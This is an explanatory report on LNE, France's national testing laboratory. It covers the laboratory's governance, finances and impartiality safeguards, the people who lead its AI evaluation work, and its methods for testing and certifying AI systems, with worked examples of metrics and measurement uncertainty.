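# LNE, France's national testing laboratory, and the people who lead its AI evaluation work

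## What LNE is and who runs it

The Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE) is the French state's measurement and testing laboratory. It maintains national reference standards for measurement, tests and certifies products for paying customers, and develops test methods for technologies that do not yet have any, including artificial intelligence. LNE is an EPIC, a French type of public body that carries out public tasks and also sells services commercially, and it earns nearly 80% of its income itself. Just under 600 people work there, most of them in Paris and at Trappes, west of the capital; subsidiaries bring the group to about 1,000. Thomas Grenon has run LNE as director general since April 2016. Grégoire Olivier, an executive at the carmaker Stellantis, chairs the board.

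Suppose a household water meter reads 102 litres after 100 litres have passed through it. To find that error, someone has to run water through a test bench that measures volume more accurately than the meter does, and the bench must be checked against something even more accurate. Each comparison is called a calibration. The chain of calibrations ends at national reference standards, which put units such as the metre and the kilogram into physical form. Metrology is the science behind this chain. Metrologists also work out the measurement uncertainty, the range within which the true value probably lies. If the bench can only place the meter's error between 1.7 and 2.3 litres, and the rules allow an error of up to 2 litres, nobody can say whether the meter passes.

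Testing covers more than accuracy. A laboratory might run the meter hot, cold and for months on end to see how well it keeps working. A third party that has seen the test results or audited the factory can then certify the meter, which means confirming in writing that it meets a stated standard. Accreditation gives the buyer a reason to trust the certifier. In France, Cofrac examines laboratories and certifiers and recognises their competence for defined tasks. The LNE group held 39 Cofrac accreditations in 2025, according to LNE's *Rapport d’activité 2025*.

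Manufacturers may sell some products, such as water meters, in the European Union only after a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows whether a product meets the legal requirements. Where that procedure needs a third party, the manufacturer must use a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated under EU law. The Ministère de l'Économie (2024) cited a Cofrac attestation from February 2023 when it again designated LNE for certain instruments under the EU directive on measuring instruments, which covers water meters. The ministry also supervises LNE, so Cofrac's opinion is more independent than the ministry's.

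*Inspection du Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE)* (de Mercey and Pillet, 2025) is the most detailed recent account of LNE by outsiders. De Mercey and Pillet are state engineers at the Conseil général de l'économie, the economy ministry's inspectorate. Between December 2024 and April 2025, they interviewed LNE's executives, staff and board members, and some outside partners. The ministry also supervises LNE, and they adjusted some of their wording after comments from LNE and the ministry's Directorate General for Enterprise (DGE). They still criticized LNE's governance, and three of the problems they raised had also been raised by an inspection in 2019.

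LNE began in 1901 as the Laboratoire national d'essais, inside the Conservatoire national des arts et métiers in Paris, to meet industry's need for measurements and tests. The Scrivener law of 10 January 1978 made it a state-owned industrial and commercial body (EPIC) and added consumer product safety and product certification to its work. In 2005 it took its present name, kept the old initials, and became head of the national metrology network. The network has ten laboratories, including units at the atomic energy commission (CEA) and the Paris Observatory, and about 225 full-time-equivalent researchers. A metrology committee helps LNE lead the network, and two ministers named its members in the Ministère de l’Économie's *Arrêté du 26 mai 2025* (2025).

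### Who controls LNE

Article R823-1 of the French Consumer Code places LNE under the minister responsible for industry. In practice, the DGE supervises it through its sub-directorate for standards, product regulation and metrology. The head of that office, Delphine Ruel, is the government commissioner attached to LNE, and Arielle Moreau, from the same office, holds the industry minister's seat on the board. The DGE is also one of the two departments that steer INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security, which LNE helped found as a member.

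The ministry directs LNE mainly through a five-year performance contract. The current one, which the state and LNE signed on 13 June 2025, runs to 2029 and sets 13 objectives with 21 indicators. As de Mercey and Pillet point out, it deals with LNE's obligations to the state and covers little of its commercial activity. That falls under LNE's own strategy, *Excellence 2030*, which the board adopted unanimously in December 2024. The state therefore negotiates targets for the work it subsidises, while LNE's board and managers are fairly free to run the work that brings in most of the revenue.

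The board has 21 members. Seven represent ministries: industry, budget, consumer affairs, labour, health, environment and research. Seven are qualified figures: four from science, industry and business, two representing consumers and one representing AFNOR, the French standards association. Staff elect the remaining seven. The board meets at least three times a year and, according to LNE, decides the annual budget, major investments and long-term strategy. The government appoints the chair by decree from among the board's members. Olivier has held the post since 2020.

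De Mercey and Pillet found that Olivier was the only one of the four members for science, industry and business who came from a company. The other three came from research or public administration. De Mercey and Pillet asked the ministry to fill the next vacancy with someone from business. By 1 March 2026, the newer qualified members included Céline Fasulo, head of the engineering school IMT Nord Europe and now the board's vice-chair, and Thomas Leopold, a toxicologist at the chemical industry association France Chimie. Olivier was still the only one of the seven qualified members listed with a post at an individual company.

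The director general, also appointed by government decree, is LNE's legal representative, carries out the board's decisions and has authority over the staff. The Ministère de l’Économie's *Décision du 30 juin 2021* (2021) cites the decree that appointed Grenon, dated 7 March 2016 and effective from 1 April. The decision, signed by two ministers, set his gross annual pay from May 2021 at €125,000 for the post, plus a personal supplement of €21,000 and up to €31,250 for meeting objectives.

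The state has not set a term for LNE's director general. The 2019 inspection recommended one, but six years later de Mercey and Pillet noted that LNE's founding decree still did not specify it. Without a term, the government has no set date by which it must renew a director or look for another. Grenon passed ten years in the post in the spring of 2026, and LNE's *125 years of expertise* (2026), a page for the laboratory's anniversary, quotes him as its head.

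Below the board, an executive committee meets every week under Grenon's chairmanship. LNE's activity report, dated March 2026, lists ten members.

| Member | Post |
|---|---|
| Thomas Grenon | Director general |
| Thomas Jeanneret | Deputy director general; infrastructure and IT |
| Maguelonne Chambon | Scientific and technological research |
| Noëlle Leforme Pedespan | Scientific and industrial metrology |
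| Ronan Le Bihan | Testing and certification |
| Érick Jourdain | Sales and marketing |
| Amélie Diowo | Finance |
| Gabriel de Menthon | Human resources |
| Georgette Rakotozafy | Accounting officer |
| Lionel Dreux | President of GMED, the medical device certification subsidiary |

Leforme Pedespan and Le Bihan run the two operational divisions, which are profit centres. The others who are LNE staff run research, sales or support. The head of the AI evaluation department has no seat. Chambon also has influence outside France. Since 2022 she has chaired the committee of the European Partnership on Metrology, the EU-backed research programme to which France is the second-largest financial contributor.

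### How the money works

LNE's revenue in 2025 was €55.9 million, 2% more than the year before, and €47.5 million of it was commercial. Metrology services brought in €20.9 million, certification a little over €14 million and testing €10 million. Testing revenue fell by 10% as industrial firms slowed their development work, while metrology revenue rose by 10% because of orders from the nuclear, defence and aerospace sectors. Research contracts came to €7.4 million. These figures exclude the state subsidy.

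LNE's *Excellence 2030* justifies combining public and commercial work on the grounds that selling services puts publicly funded research to use and that the income helps pay for more of it. The accounts support the claim about income. In 2025 the commercial side made a surplus of €6.5 million, of which €2.9 million covered a shortfall in the public tasks, leaving a net profit of €3.6 million. The shortfall had been only €1.2 million the year before.

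Part of the reason is the subsidy, which LNE says was cut by 7.2% in 2025 after a long decline. De Mercey and Pillet calculate that the ministry's annual support for French metrology stayed between €23 million and €24 million from 2014 to 2024, a loss of nearly 20% after inflation. They also cite LNE figures showing that for every million euros of GDP, France spends about €8.50 on its national metrology programme, the United Kingdom about €29 and Germany about €42. The inspectors advise caution because countries organise metrology differently, but the gap is probably too wide to be explained by differences in bookkeeping. They recommended that the state at least keep the subsidy stable in real terms, and warned that the commercial surplus might not always cover the shortfall.

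LNE has responded to pressure on its finances with what it calls managing by margin. For about ten years, it has set each area of activity a margin target instead of a revenue target. Its cost accounts separate public tasks from commercial ones, so LNE can check that the subsidy pays only for public tasks. Commercial activities may never run at a loss, and public ones should come as close as they can to breaking even. Operational directors, heads of department and sales staff receive bonuses that depend on the margins they achieve.

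This has worked financially. When energy prices added about €4 million to costs in 2023, LNE raised its prices by 8% on average and still made a profit that year. But LNE also has public duties, and the method has led it to do less of the work that nobody pays for. Its experts help write technical standards, and the previous performance contract set a target of 11,000 hours a year for this work. They spent 10,860 hours on it in 2022, 8,692 in 2023 and 7,585 in 2024, a decline LNE blamed on insufficient public-service budgets. The new contract lowers the target to 7,000. LNE told its board that it was leaving the standards committees on toy safety, tobacco and fire resistance because it had stopped working in those areas. It stayed on the committees for AI, quantum technology and nanotechnology. It had also stopped testing toys and childcare articles for market surveillance, because the tests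 lost money and the authorities seldom asked for them.

A laboratory with a limited budget has to set priorities, and the difficulty is deciding who sets them. The ministry told the inspectors that it did not dispute LNE's right to change its priorities, but expected to discuss changes beforehand because standards work is support for the state. De Mercey and Pillet therefore recommended regular consultation.

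Pay is a large cost that Grenon does not fully control. The state limits how fast average pay may rise at public bodies, and applies this limit to LNE even though customers provide most of LNE's income and nearly all its staff come from the private sector. LNE has asked several times to leave this system, but as far as the inspectors could tell, it has not succeeded. They recommended that the budget ministry reopen the discussion and that LNE reform a bonus scheme that in practice rewarded seniority. In November 2025 management and unions signed an agreement on a new pay and job classification framework.

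### The question of impartiality

A manufacturer can buy tests from LNE, hold a certificate from LNE or one of its subsidiaries, and build its product to a standard that LNE's experts helped to draft. The ministry that regulates the product may also take technical advice from LNE. None of this is improper in itself, and a standards committee would write poor standards if none of its members knew how to measure what the standards cover. But a laboratory gains when a standard requires tests that it sells, and a certifier gains when its clients stay certified. Bonuses tied to margins give managers a personal interest as well.

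Several arrangements limit the risk. Cofrac's accreditation standards require certifiers to be impartial. Separate companies also handle some of the certification. GMED certifies medical devices, and BYCYB has handled cybersecurity and AI since August 2025. Both are legally separate from LNE but still have financial ties to it. LNE owns all of GMED and half of BYCYB, and GMED paid it €2 million in royalties in 2025.

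An ethics committee with an outside chair deals with conflicts of interest inside LNE. It advises the director general, who is also answerable for the commercial results. The 2019 inspectors wanted LNE to widen the committee's remit to professional conduct and attach it to the board. De Mercey and Pillet describe no case of a biased test or certificate, but they found that the committee did not really report to the board. Management said only that it could provide some information on the matters the committee had handled, and some people who attend board meetings wanted to follow the committee's work more closely.

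The inspectors' first recommendation was that LNE place the committee under the board when it enlarges the committee's remit. LNE has accepted the wider remit. Its performance contract for 2025–2029 provides for a change in the committee's membership so that the committee can also deal with impartiality and professional conduct, and adds an indicator on measures against corruption and similar offences. The contract does not provide for moving the committee out from under the director general.

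## The people who lead LNE's AI work and the means they have

LNE's department for evaluating AI has about fifteen engineers and PhDs, roughly a fortieth of the laboratory's staff. Doctoral students, postdocs and trainees regularly join them. Agnès Delaborde headed the department in 2025. She probably reported to Thomas Grenon through Stéphane Jourdain, head of environmental and medical testing, and then Ronan Le Bihan, director of testing and certification. The evidence for this is indirect. De Mercey and Pillet name Le Bihan and his deputy, then Jourdain and Delaborde, one after another in their list of interviewees, but do not give Delaborde's directorate. DirectIndustry's *Evaluating AI* (2024), a trade magazine article, presents Jourdain as the leader of the team that tests AI. He is not Érick Jourdain, the sales director on the executive committee.

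In DirectIndustry's 2024 interview *France's Plans for AI Evaluation*, Stéphane Jourdain treated AI as one more product to test, with the same approach LNE uses for waterproofing or electromagnetic compatibility. If the department belongs to testing and certification, it is part of a profit centre. LNE ties department heads' bonuses to margins, so Delaborde would then have a personal reason to look for paying customers as well as interesting research.

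Maguelonne Chambon, the director of scientific and technological research, influences AI work through research policy. Her directorate is a cost centre that deals with clients and outside partners. LNE prefers research projects in which others pay at least half, and it has concentrated its research on fields with large public programmes. AI and quantum technology qualify because of France 2030, the state's investment plan. Money also comes from the European Partnership on Metrology, whose committee Chambon chairs. She is also vice-president of EURAMET, the association of national metrology institutes that coordinates the partnership. Delaborde's engineers do both research and commercial projects, so in practice two directorates probably set their priorities.

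### Agnès Delaborde and Guillaume Avrin

Delaborde joined LNE after several years at the national research centre CNRS and Sorbonne University. She studies how new technologies affect their users and industry, including questions of psychology, ethics, performance and safety. At LNE she has coordinated projects on language processing and on agricultural, industrial and medical robots. She also advises the labour ministry and the nuclear safety authority, among others, on what the rules for AI require. These details come from her biography for the April 2025 Singapore Conference on AI, SCAI's *Agnes Delaborde* (2025), which gives her title as head of department for the evaluation of AI and cybersecurity.

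Delaborde's clearest statement on measuring AI is a set of slides, *IA en métrologie et métrologie pour l’IA* (2025). She asks how rigorously anyone can estimate an AI system's performance, and notes that people often regard the existing methods as empirical and subjective, with uncertainties that accumulate unchecked. She then goes through the principles of metrology one by one and finds an open question about nearly all of them.

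Delaborde asks which units and reference metrics to use for AI, which has no agreed unit like the litre for water meters. She also asks how to calibrate a test bench that exists only as a computer simulation. If the simulated floor has more grip than a real one, a robot may pass the test and then fall over in a hospital corridor. To estimate measurement uncertainty, metrologists need to know which factors influence a result and under what conditions the system is meant to work, but for many AI systems nobody has written those conditions down.

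Reference values may be the hardest part. Jourdain told DirectIndustry that LNE often compares a system's output with data that people have labelled. For a weeding robot, an agronomist marks the weeds in thousands of photographs. The agronomist's judgement serves as the reference standard, like the one used to test a water meter, but a second agronomist might mark some of the plants differently. Such disagreement limits how finely the test can separate two good robots, however many photographs LNE uses.

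Delaborde says the field needs agreed reference methods and performance criteria, and should borrow good practice from other disciplines. She leaves open whether any method will be general enough to keep up with the technology. She also thinks nobody has properly defined the risks of AI or established which are realistic or probable, but that effective safeguards are still indispensable. She holds these views even though her department sells AI tests. Without settled units, the tests can still be used to compare two systems that have run on the same data, but they are a weaker basis for predicting how either system will perform elsewhere.

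Some of the research is meant to close these gaps. Delaborde's slides describe Qumphy, a EURAMET project from 2023 to 2026 on machine learning models that analyse pulse signals recorded with light, as a smartwatch does. The tasks include detecting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and estimating blood pressure. The researchers want to know whether a model's stated confidence can be trusted. If a model gives each of a hundred recordings an 80% probability of atrial fibrillation, about eighty of them should show it. One common measure, the expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gaps between each group's average confidence and its actual accuracy, giving larger groups more weight. If the error is low, the stated probabilities are about right overall, and a doctor could treat them a little like the uncertainty on any other measurement, at least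 for patients similar to those in the data.

Guillaume Avrin ran the department before Delaborde and was already its head in March 2021, when the French AI news site ActuIA interviewed him. LNE had recently won government funding for LE.IA, its laboratory for evaluating AI. Avrin worked on test protocols, metrics and test environments, and coordinated international groups that hoped to agree on a metrology for AI. According to the OECD's *Guillaume Avrin*, a 2022 conference biography, he was also an expert on trustworthy AI for the European Commission, several ministries, the French health authority and Cofrac, the body that accredits LNE. That one person held all these roles suggests that few people in France then knew how to test AI.

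Avrin was still at LNE in that biography, so he left in 2022 or later. ActuIA's undated profile, *Guillaume Avrin*, lists him as France's national coordinator for AI, but does not show whether he still held that post in late 2026. His move put someone who knew LNE's methods in charge of coordinating national AI policy while the laboratory's AI research depended on public programmes. This may have helped LNE get its views heard, although neither the profile nor the inspection describes any favour to his former employer.

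### What Grenon has said about AI and sovereignty

Grenon made his fullest public remarks on AI in May 2024, when LNE opened the second LE.IA platform at Trappes. He told DirectIndustry that testing whether AI is efficient, robust, safe and ethical requires a new branch of measurement science. He also said LNE conceived LE.IA in 2018 to address sovereignty, innovation and competitiveness, and to check that AI complies with "our ethical values, our French values, and our European values".

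Grenon did not say what sovereignty would require of a test laboratory. The statement probably meant that France should be able to check AI products, including foreign ones, without relying on the developer or a laboratory abroad. That is a reasonable aim, and LNE is well placed to pursue it because it already does this for other products.

Values are harder to turn into a test. Jourdain's account in DirectIndustry was more modest than his director's. He said that ethical criteria differ between countries and that LNE would take its guidance from policymakers. If Europe ruled that software for sorting job applications must not discriminate by country of birth, LNE could build that into an evaluation. Until someone makes such a rule, a laboratory that tests for French values has to decide for itself what they are. Jourdain also saw little point in France having different rules from everyone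 else, which fits poorly with the idea of testing for specifically French values.

Grenon's emphasis seems to have shifted since. LNE's *Rapport d'activité 2024* has a line beside the editorial, presumably his, that calls 2024 a turning point in AI evaluation after more than fifteen years of investment. His editorial in the 2025 report covers quantum technology, cybersecurity and medical devices but does not mention AI. Sovereignty became more prominent. The 2024 report described part of LNE's vocation as supporting technological breakthroughs that bring real change, and the 2025 report changed this to breakthroughs with "une dimension de souveraineté". An editorial is weak evidence of a director's priorities, and the 2025 report gives AI a full page further on. But this one fits what the inspectors found when they looked at the AI business.

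### An AI business at a crossroads

De Mercey and Pillet concluded that LNE was at a crossroads on AI, because its research was active but commercial returns were slow to arrive. In 2024, AI research brought in €1.153 million through 19 study contracts, roughly a sixth of LNE's study-contract income that year. This was €120,000, or about 12%, more than in 2023.

The AI research contracts were worth little for a laboratory with national ambitions, averaging about €61,000 each. LNE's payroll in 2024 was €45.7 million for 589 people, or about €78,000 each, so the contracts would have covered the pay of fifteen average employees and left nothing for equipment or overheads. More research doesn't solve this by itself, because when outsiders fund only half of a project, LNE has to pay for the other half.

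Outside funders have paid for most of the equipment. The inspectors put the cost of the platform that opened in 2024 at €1.5 million, although the contributions they list add up to almost €1.7 million. The European Union provided €750,000 and the public investment bank Bpifrance €390,000. LNE put in €347,000 of its own money, and it still needs customers to keep the platform busy.

Fewer of those customers came than LNE had hoped. Commercial AI work stalled in 2024 when public contracts ended and LNE could not replace them, so part of the commercial business had depended on the state as well. LNE acknowledged to the inspectors that the business was falling short and explained that mainly public authorities called on it for AI work. The inspectors added that the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence, was changing the rules, and that firms, especially small ones,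 were not spending money on tests because they were too unsure what it would require.

This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. When DirectIndustry asked Jourdain who paid for evaluations, he described sellers who wanted to advertise an independent assessment and buyers who wanted to compare products. Both came voluntarily, and LNE could not insist on safety tests because no law required them. Customers mostly wanted to know whether a system was effective and productive, and often overlooked ethics. LE.IA is also aimed at start-ups and small companies, which get discounts of 20% to 40% thanks to European funding, while large carmakers can afford their own simulators. So even clear rules might leave LNE with many customers who can't pay much.

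There is some evidence that the AI Act can also create demand. Median Technologies, a French company that makes software for lung cancer screening, knew its product would count as high-risk and asked LNE in 2025 to review it before the Act's obligations applied. It wanted an outside check on its own results and a partner it could trust with confidential information. But the work was part of a European programme that subsidises such evaluations, so it is weak evidence that companies would pay full price.

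When the inspectors visited, LNE was responding by continuing to look for customers for the new platform and starting an analysis of its AI strategy. It also explained the AI Act to start-ups through French Tech Paris-Saclay, a local start-up network, and ran awareness sessions with chambers of commerce. The 2019 inspection had urged LNE to develop AI research and AI business at the same time, if possible with Inria, the national computer science research institute. De Mercey and Pillet judged that LNE had followed this advice mainly on the research side. LNE reached its agreement with Inria in May 2024.

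The figures for 2025 do not show whether the business has recovered. LNE reported record income from research contracts but did not say how much of it came from AI. Most of the AI work it described that year was for public bodies or in publicly funded projects, so the pattern the inspectors had found seems to have continued. LNE's accounts are also harder to interpret now, because the half-owned BYCYB handles AI certification. If that market grows, the sales will appear in BYCYB's accounts, and LNE will receive only royalties and its share of any profit. Royalties from BYCYB for 2025 were €34,000, for cybersecurity and AI together.

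### Recruitment and pay

In 2024 LNE advertised for a robotics and embedded AI engineer to help build an evaluation centre with Inria. LNE wrote that it wanted the best people in every branch of AI and that its team had about fifteen people. Delaborde's biography from April 2025 gives the same number. The biography may be out of date, but there is no sign of the rapid growth that an international centre would need.

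LNE plans to hire, and under its strategy for 2030 its total staff may grow by up to 5% by the end of the decade, mainly in the operational divisions. The strategy lists AI evaluation among the fields with high potential. The increase would be about thirty people at most, divided between AI and other growing fields. Doctoral students may not make up for the limited hiring. LNE had between 19 and 24 of them each year from 2021 to 2024, and its new contract with the state sets a minimum of 15.

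De Mercey and Pillet considered recruiting and keeping skilled people LNE's main management problem, and LNE's 2024 risk register ranks the loss of skills among its three most serious risks. The state limits average pay rises, which makes it harder to recruit and keep staff. LNE told the inspectors that its limit was towards the low end for public bodies, and that the state set it months after the board had approved the budget. A manager who wants to match an outside offer may therefore not know how much money is available. LNE had seemed close to leaving the pay-limit system in 2024.

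LNE can raise pay somewhat through bonuses. Individual year-end bonuses average 5% of annual pay, and managers and sales staff can earn up to 15% more for meeting objectives. Profit-sharing reached its maximum of 6% of payroll in both 2024 and 2025. An AI engineer who manages nobody gets the year-end bonus and a share of the profits, but not the bonus for meeting objectives. The inspectors do not discuss AI salaries separately, but a specialist whom technology companies also want to hire would probably notice the difference.

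LNE's staff also contributed to the delay by narrowly voting down a new pay scale in 2022. The agreement of November 2025 took effect in January 2026. LNE describes the new system as clearer and fairer, with pay that rises more steadily over a career and depends more on individual performance. Staff had asked for better recognition of individual performance in a June 2025 survey. In 2025 LNE also appointed about a dozen technical experts as activity managers, a new level between heads of department and their teams, which gives specialists a route to promotion.

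The agreement can change how LNE divides its pay rises, but the state still limits their average size. Despite this limit, LNE recruited 93 people in 2025 and ended the year with 613 staff. Whether the new system helps the AI department will depend on how much of the available money LNE is willing to give to a small team whose commercial work has so far disappointed.

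## How LNE tests AI systems and how they are certified

By March 2024 LNE had carried out more than 950 evaluations of AI systems, according to its sales leaflet *Certification de processus pour l'intelligence artificielle*. Many dealt with language, images or robots. An evaluation measures how well one system does one task. The LNE group also sells AI certificates, which confirm that a company follows good practice when it develops or manages AI. A company can hold one even if no one outside the company has tested its model.

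### An evaluation from plan to report

In its work for Median Technologies, which makes lung cancer screening software, LNE as usual wrote an evaluation plan before testing. The plan set out the task, the input and output data, the metrics and the protocol. Settling these in advance stops anyone from picking the metric that makes the results look best.

Median's software reads low-dose CT scans, locates each nodule in the lungs and estimates how likely it is to be malignant. LNE tested its two most critical functions. A plan also has to state the conditions of use, because a score applies only under those conditions. This product is for screening, where most people are healthy. Median is working on another version for nodules that doctors find by chance, which would need new tests for those patients.

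Two common metrics for such software are sensitivity, the share of cancers it finds, and specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. LNE gives 93.3% and 92.4% for Median's product, without stating who measured them, and adds that there are very few false positives. Whether false positives are few compared with the cancers found depends on how many of the people screened are ill. Suppose 10,000 people have a scan and 100 of them have cancer. If the percentages apply to whole patients, the software would find 93 of the cancers and also flag about 750 healthy people, so only one flagged person in nine would have cancer. This may be acceptable if doctors re-examine every flagged scan, but they would have nearly 850 to check.

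Evaluators then need test scans for which they already know the answer, for instance from a biopsy. The developer must not have used those scans in training, or the software may score well because it has memorised them. Median says LNE helped it check that its training and test data were suitable and free of bias.

LNE then put the results in a report and compared them with Median's own, to see whether the software met the objectives set during its design. This comparison can expose a developer's mistakes or optimism. But Median had chosen the objectives, so meeting them doesn't show that they were high enough for patients.

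### Scores and their uncertainty

Speech recognition has a simpler metric, the word error rate. Evaluators compare the software's transcript with a reference that a person has written, and count the wrong, missing and extra words:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference

Suppose a soldier says "do not cross the old bridge before dawn" and the software writes "do cross the old fridge before the dawn". It has deleted "not", substituted "fridge" for "bridge" and inserted "the". Three errors in eight spoken words give a word error rate of 37.5%. All three errors count equally, even though a reader would probably correct "fridge" and the missing "not" reverses the order. A low word error rate is therefore weak evidence that a transcript is safe to act on.

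A real test uses far more speech. If the software makes 600 substitutions, 250 deletions and 150 insertions in 10,000 words, its error rate is 10%. The uncertainty in that figure comes mainly from the data and repeatability.

A different sample of 10,000 words would have given a slightly different score. If every error were independent, the 95% margin would be about 0.6 percentage points either way. In practice errors cluster, because the software may struggle with one accent or one noisy radio. With only ten speakers in the test, the true margin could be several times wider. Evaluators can estimate it by drawing ten speakers at random from the ten, allowing repeats, and recomputing the score. They repeat this about a thousand times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the scores, though that range is rough with so few speakers.

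Repeatability means that the same system gives the same result when tested again. Many language models choose their words partly at random, and a robot's timing varies from run to run. Suppose five runs on the same recordings give error rates of 9.6%, 9.9%, 10.0%, 10.1% and 10.4%. The average is 10.0% and the standard deviation, a measure of the spread, is about 0.3 points. If a rival system has an error rate of 9.8% in a single run, that isn't enough to tell which system is better. More runs would make the average more certain, but they would not make up for having too few speakers.

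LNE faces these problems in ARCHER, a project to evaluate language AI for defence. It began in 2025 and is due to last five years, with money from the European Defence Fund. Three European consortia are entering systems in a series of contests. The systems have to transcribe audio, read text in images, translate, and identify topics or situations in content. In the field, they also have to cope with difficulties that are uncommon in office use, such as rare languages and background noise. LNE helps define the evaluation and analyse the results.

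LNE's *Rapport recherche 2025* (2025) quotes Olivier Galibert, who leads the project at LNE, on the indicators his team has devised, which sum up performance on complex tasks in a few figures. These help a defence ministry choose a system, but the ranking can depend on the weight given to each task. For example, if one system scores 90 for transcription and 60 for translation, and another scores 70 and 78, the first wins by 75 to 74 with equal weights. If translation counts double, the second wins by about 75 to 70. The army that will use the system should probably have a say in the weights.

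LNE held a dry run in 2025 to check the process and planned to start the first real phase in 2026. For that phase it developed what it calls an oracle, a protocol for studying how people and machines interact. The oracle probably stands in for a human user, so that every system gets the same answers to its questions. The 2025 report describes the design of the contests and contains no scores.

### The three LE.IA platforms

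Robots are harder to test with a fixed set of recordings because their movements change what they see next, so evaluators need scenarios that react to what the robot does. LNE planned LE.IA as three platforms for this purpose, starting with pure simulation and ending with physical trials.

LE.IA Simulation, in service since 2023, tests the algorithm alone. The simulator presents a virtual scene, the algorithm chooses a movement, and the simulator calculates what happens next. According to de Mercey and Pillet, LNE can run several million variations of an environment this way and repeat any of them exactly, so a change in the score comes from the system rather than the set-up. The test leaves out the robot's control loop and the time the robot needs to process data. An algorithm that chooses the right path in simulation may take half a second too long on the robot's own computer, during which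 a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel another 75 centimetres.

Even if a robot never fails in simulation, some risk remains, and evaluators can calculate an upper bound on it. If the robot fails with probability p in each run, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound on p, at 95% confidence, is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n. The bound is about 1% after 300 runs without a failure and about one in a million after three million.

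The formula holds only if the runs are independent and resemble the conditions in which people will use the robot. Three million versions of one corridor, each with slightly different lighting, are closer to one test than to three million. Any error in the simulator, such as a floor with too much grip, recurs in every run. Millions of variations are therefore much more useful for finding failures than for proving that there are none.

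LNE used virtual tests in ULTIMATE, a European project on hybrid AI that ended in 2025 and was coordinated by Thales Research & Technology. Hybrid AI combines machine learning with rules written by experts. In a factory, for example, a learned component might recognise a worker's hand, while a written rule stops the robot arm whenever a hand comes too close. The rule is easy to check, but it can't stop the arm if the learned component misses the hand, so evaluators have to test the two together.

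LNE's researchers built test databases for two cases. In the first, a robot worked alongside a person, and the researchers assessed both its productivity and its safety. Both are necessary, since a robot that stops at every movement is safe but gets nothing done. In the second, a robot working alone had to identify and sort objects. Daniel Caon, who led the project at LNE, said the team started from videos of a real situation and made a digital twin, a virtual copy whose details they could change. They varied the strength, direction and colour of the light, and the operator's appearance, gestures and posture.

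This is a good way to find out whether a robot works only under the factory's usual lighting. It is less suited to events nobody thought to include, such as an operator tripping and grabbing the robot arm. LNE reports the method but no measured results, so it is not yet clear how well the hybrid systems did or whether the virtual scores matched those from a real workshop.

At LE.IA Immersion, which it opened at Trappes on 14 May 2024, LNE combines simulation with the real robot. The robot stands in a room with 360-degree video projection and receives data from the simulator while running on its own computer and battery. LNE can therefore measure its reaction time and check whether the software still performs well with limited computing power. The inspectors describe a two-legged robot whose movement and decisions LNE tested in a virtual environment.

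Immersion can fail to reproduce mainly physical contact. A projected puddle isn't slippery, and a projected door handle offers no resistance. Some sensors also need special treatment. A lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, would detect the projection screen instead of the street shown on it, unless LNE fed it artificial data.

De Mercey and Pillet list two smaller contributions to the platform besides those from the European Union, Bpifrance and LNE: €82,000 from PRISSMA, a French project on the safety of autonomous vehicles, and €100,000 from the Saint-Quentin-en-Yvelines urban area, where Trappes lies. The listed contributions add up to €1.669 million, more than the stated €1.5 million.

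LE.IA Action would test what robots physically do. LNE had not built it when the inspectors reported in September 2025, and they expected it to launch "in the coming years". The plans include a climate chamber to test whether robots still work in heat or cold, and cameras to track their movements. Robots would cross rough ground, navigate mazes, turn valves and open doors. Some of the modules may resemble those of NIST, the American standards institute.

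Physical trials would show whether the simulated floor was realistic, but they are slow. If each run takes ten minutes, 300 runs take 50 hours, and even if none fails, they only support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%. A controlled test hall also differs from a muddy field or a crowded ward. LNE will probably need all three platforms for any robot that could hurt someone, using simulation to find the difficult cases and Action to check some of them.

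### What an AI certificate covers

LNE set up a working group of developers, evaluators and users in 2020 to write its standard for AI processes, and invited public comments on it. LNE's *Certification of processes for AI* explains what the standard covers. It applies to machine learning in any sector, but not to software that consists only of written rules. A company has to control four processes:

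- **Design:** turning what the customer needs, and what laws and standards demand, into specifications.
- **Development:** training the system and controlling the quality of its data.
- **Evaluation:** choosing protocols, metrics and tools, and checking the system against its specifications before release.
- **Maintenance:** making sure that the system still meets those specifications in use, since its performance may get worse over time.

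The standard sets no requirements for the AI function itself. A speech recognition company could specify an error rate of 30%, show that it had measured the rate properly, and meet this part of the standard with a poor product. The certificate can help a buyer choose between suppliers, but a buyer comparing products still needs test results. LNE therefore overstates the certificate's value when it advertises it as an objective basis for choosing between AI products.

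A company that wants the certificate first gets a quote. Auditors then study its documents and carry out an initial audit, and a review committee considers the file before the certification decision. Follow-up audits take place after 12 and 24 months, and a renewal audit after three years. A company may release dozens of model versions between two audits, so the certificate's value depends on how well the company itself checks each new version.

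Certified companies include the road builder Colas (for a product called Infracare), the DataLab of the bank Crédit Agricole, and the consultancy Axionable. Sébastien Denaës of Colas said certification had reassured potential customers. Crédit Agricole's representatives described it as an essential step in preparing for the AI Act. LNE chose these testimonials for its sales page, so they are better evidence of why companies buy the certificate than of whether it improves their AI.

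The group also sells certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. LNE's *ISO 42001 certification* says the standard is for organisations that develop or use AI, so a company that only buys AI can also be certified. *Certification of Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) of ISO/IEC 42001*, a service page from agrifoodTEF, an EU-backed testing network for farming and food, lists risk management, AI impact assessment and system life-cycle management among the main controls.

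If a bank used a model to detect fraud, only testers would find out how well it works, by measuring how many frauds it misses. An auditor for LNE's process standard would ask how the bank trained the model, chose the test data and monitors the model now. An ISO 42001 auditor would look at how the bank manages AI as a whole, including who is responsible for the risks and what happens to customers whose cards it blocks by mistake.

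### BYCYB and its accreditation

LNE no longer runs this certification business itself. In March 2025, LNE and CRYPT.ON IT, a specialist in cybersecurity and cryptography, announced a company called BYCYB. LNE transferred its certification of information technology systems to BYCYB on 1 August, and valued the business it contributed at €1.7 million in its accounts. BYCYB started with 25 staff from CRYPT.ON IT and LNE's cybersecurity certification department, and had revenue of €1.1 million from August to December. Grégoire Morlang is its director of operations. LNE's training leaflet *CYB-CRYPTO* (2025) also lists him as head of a cryptography course.

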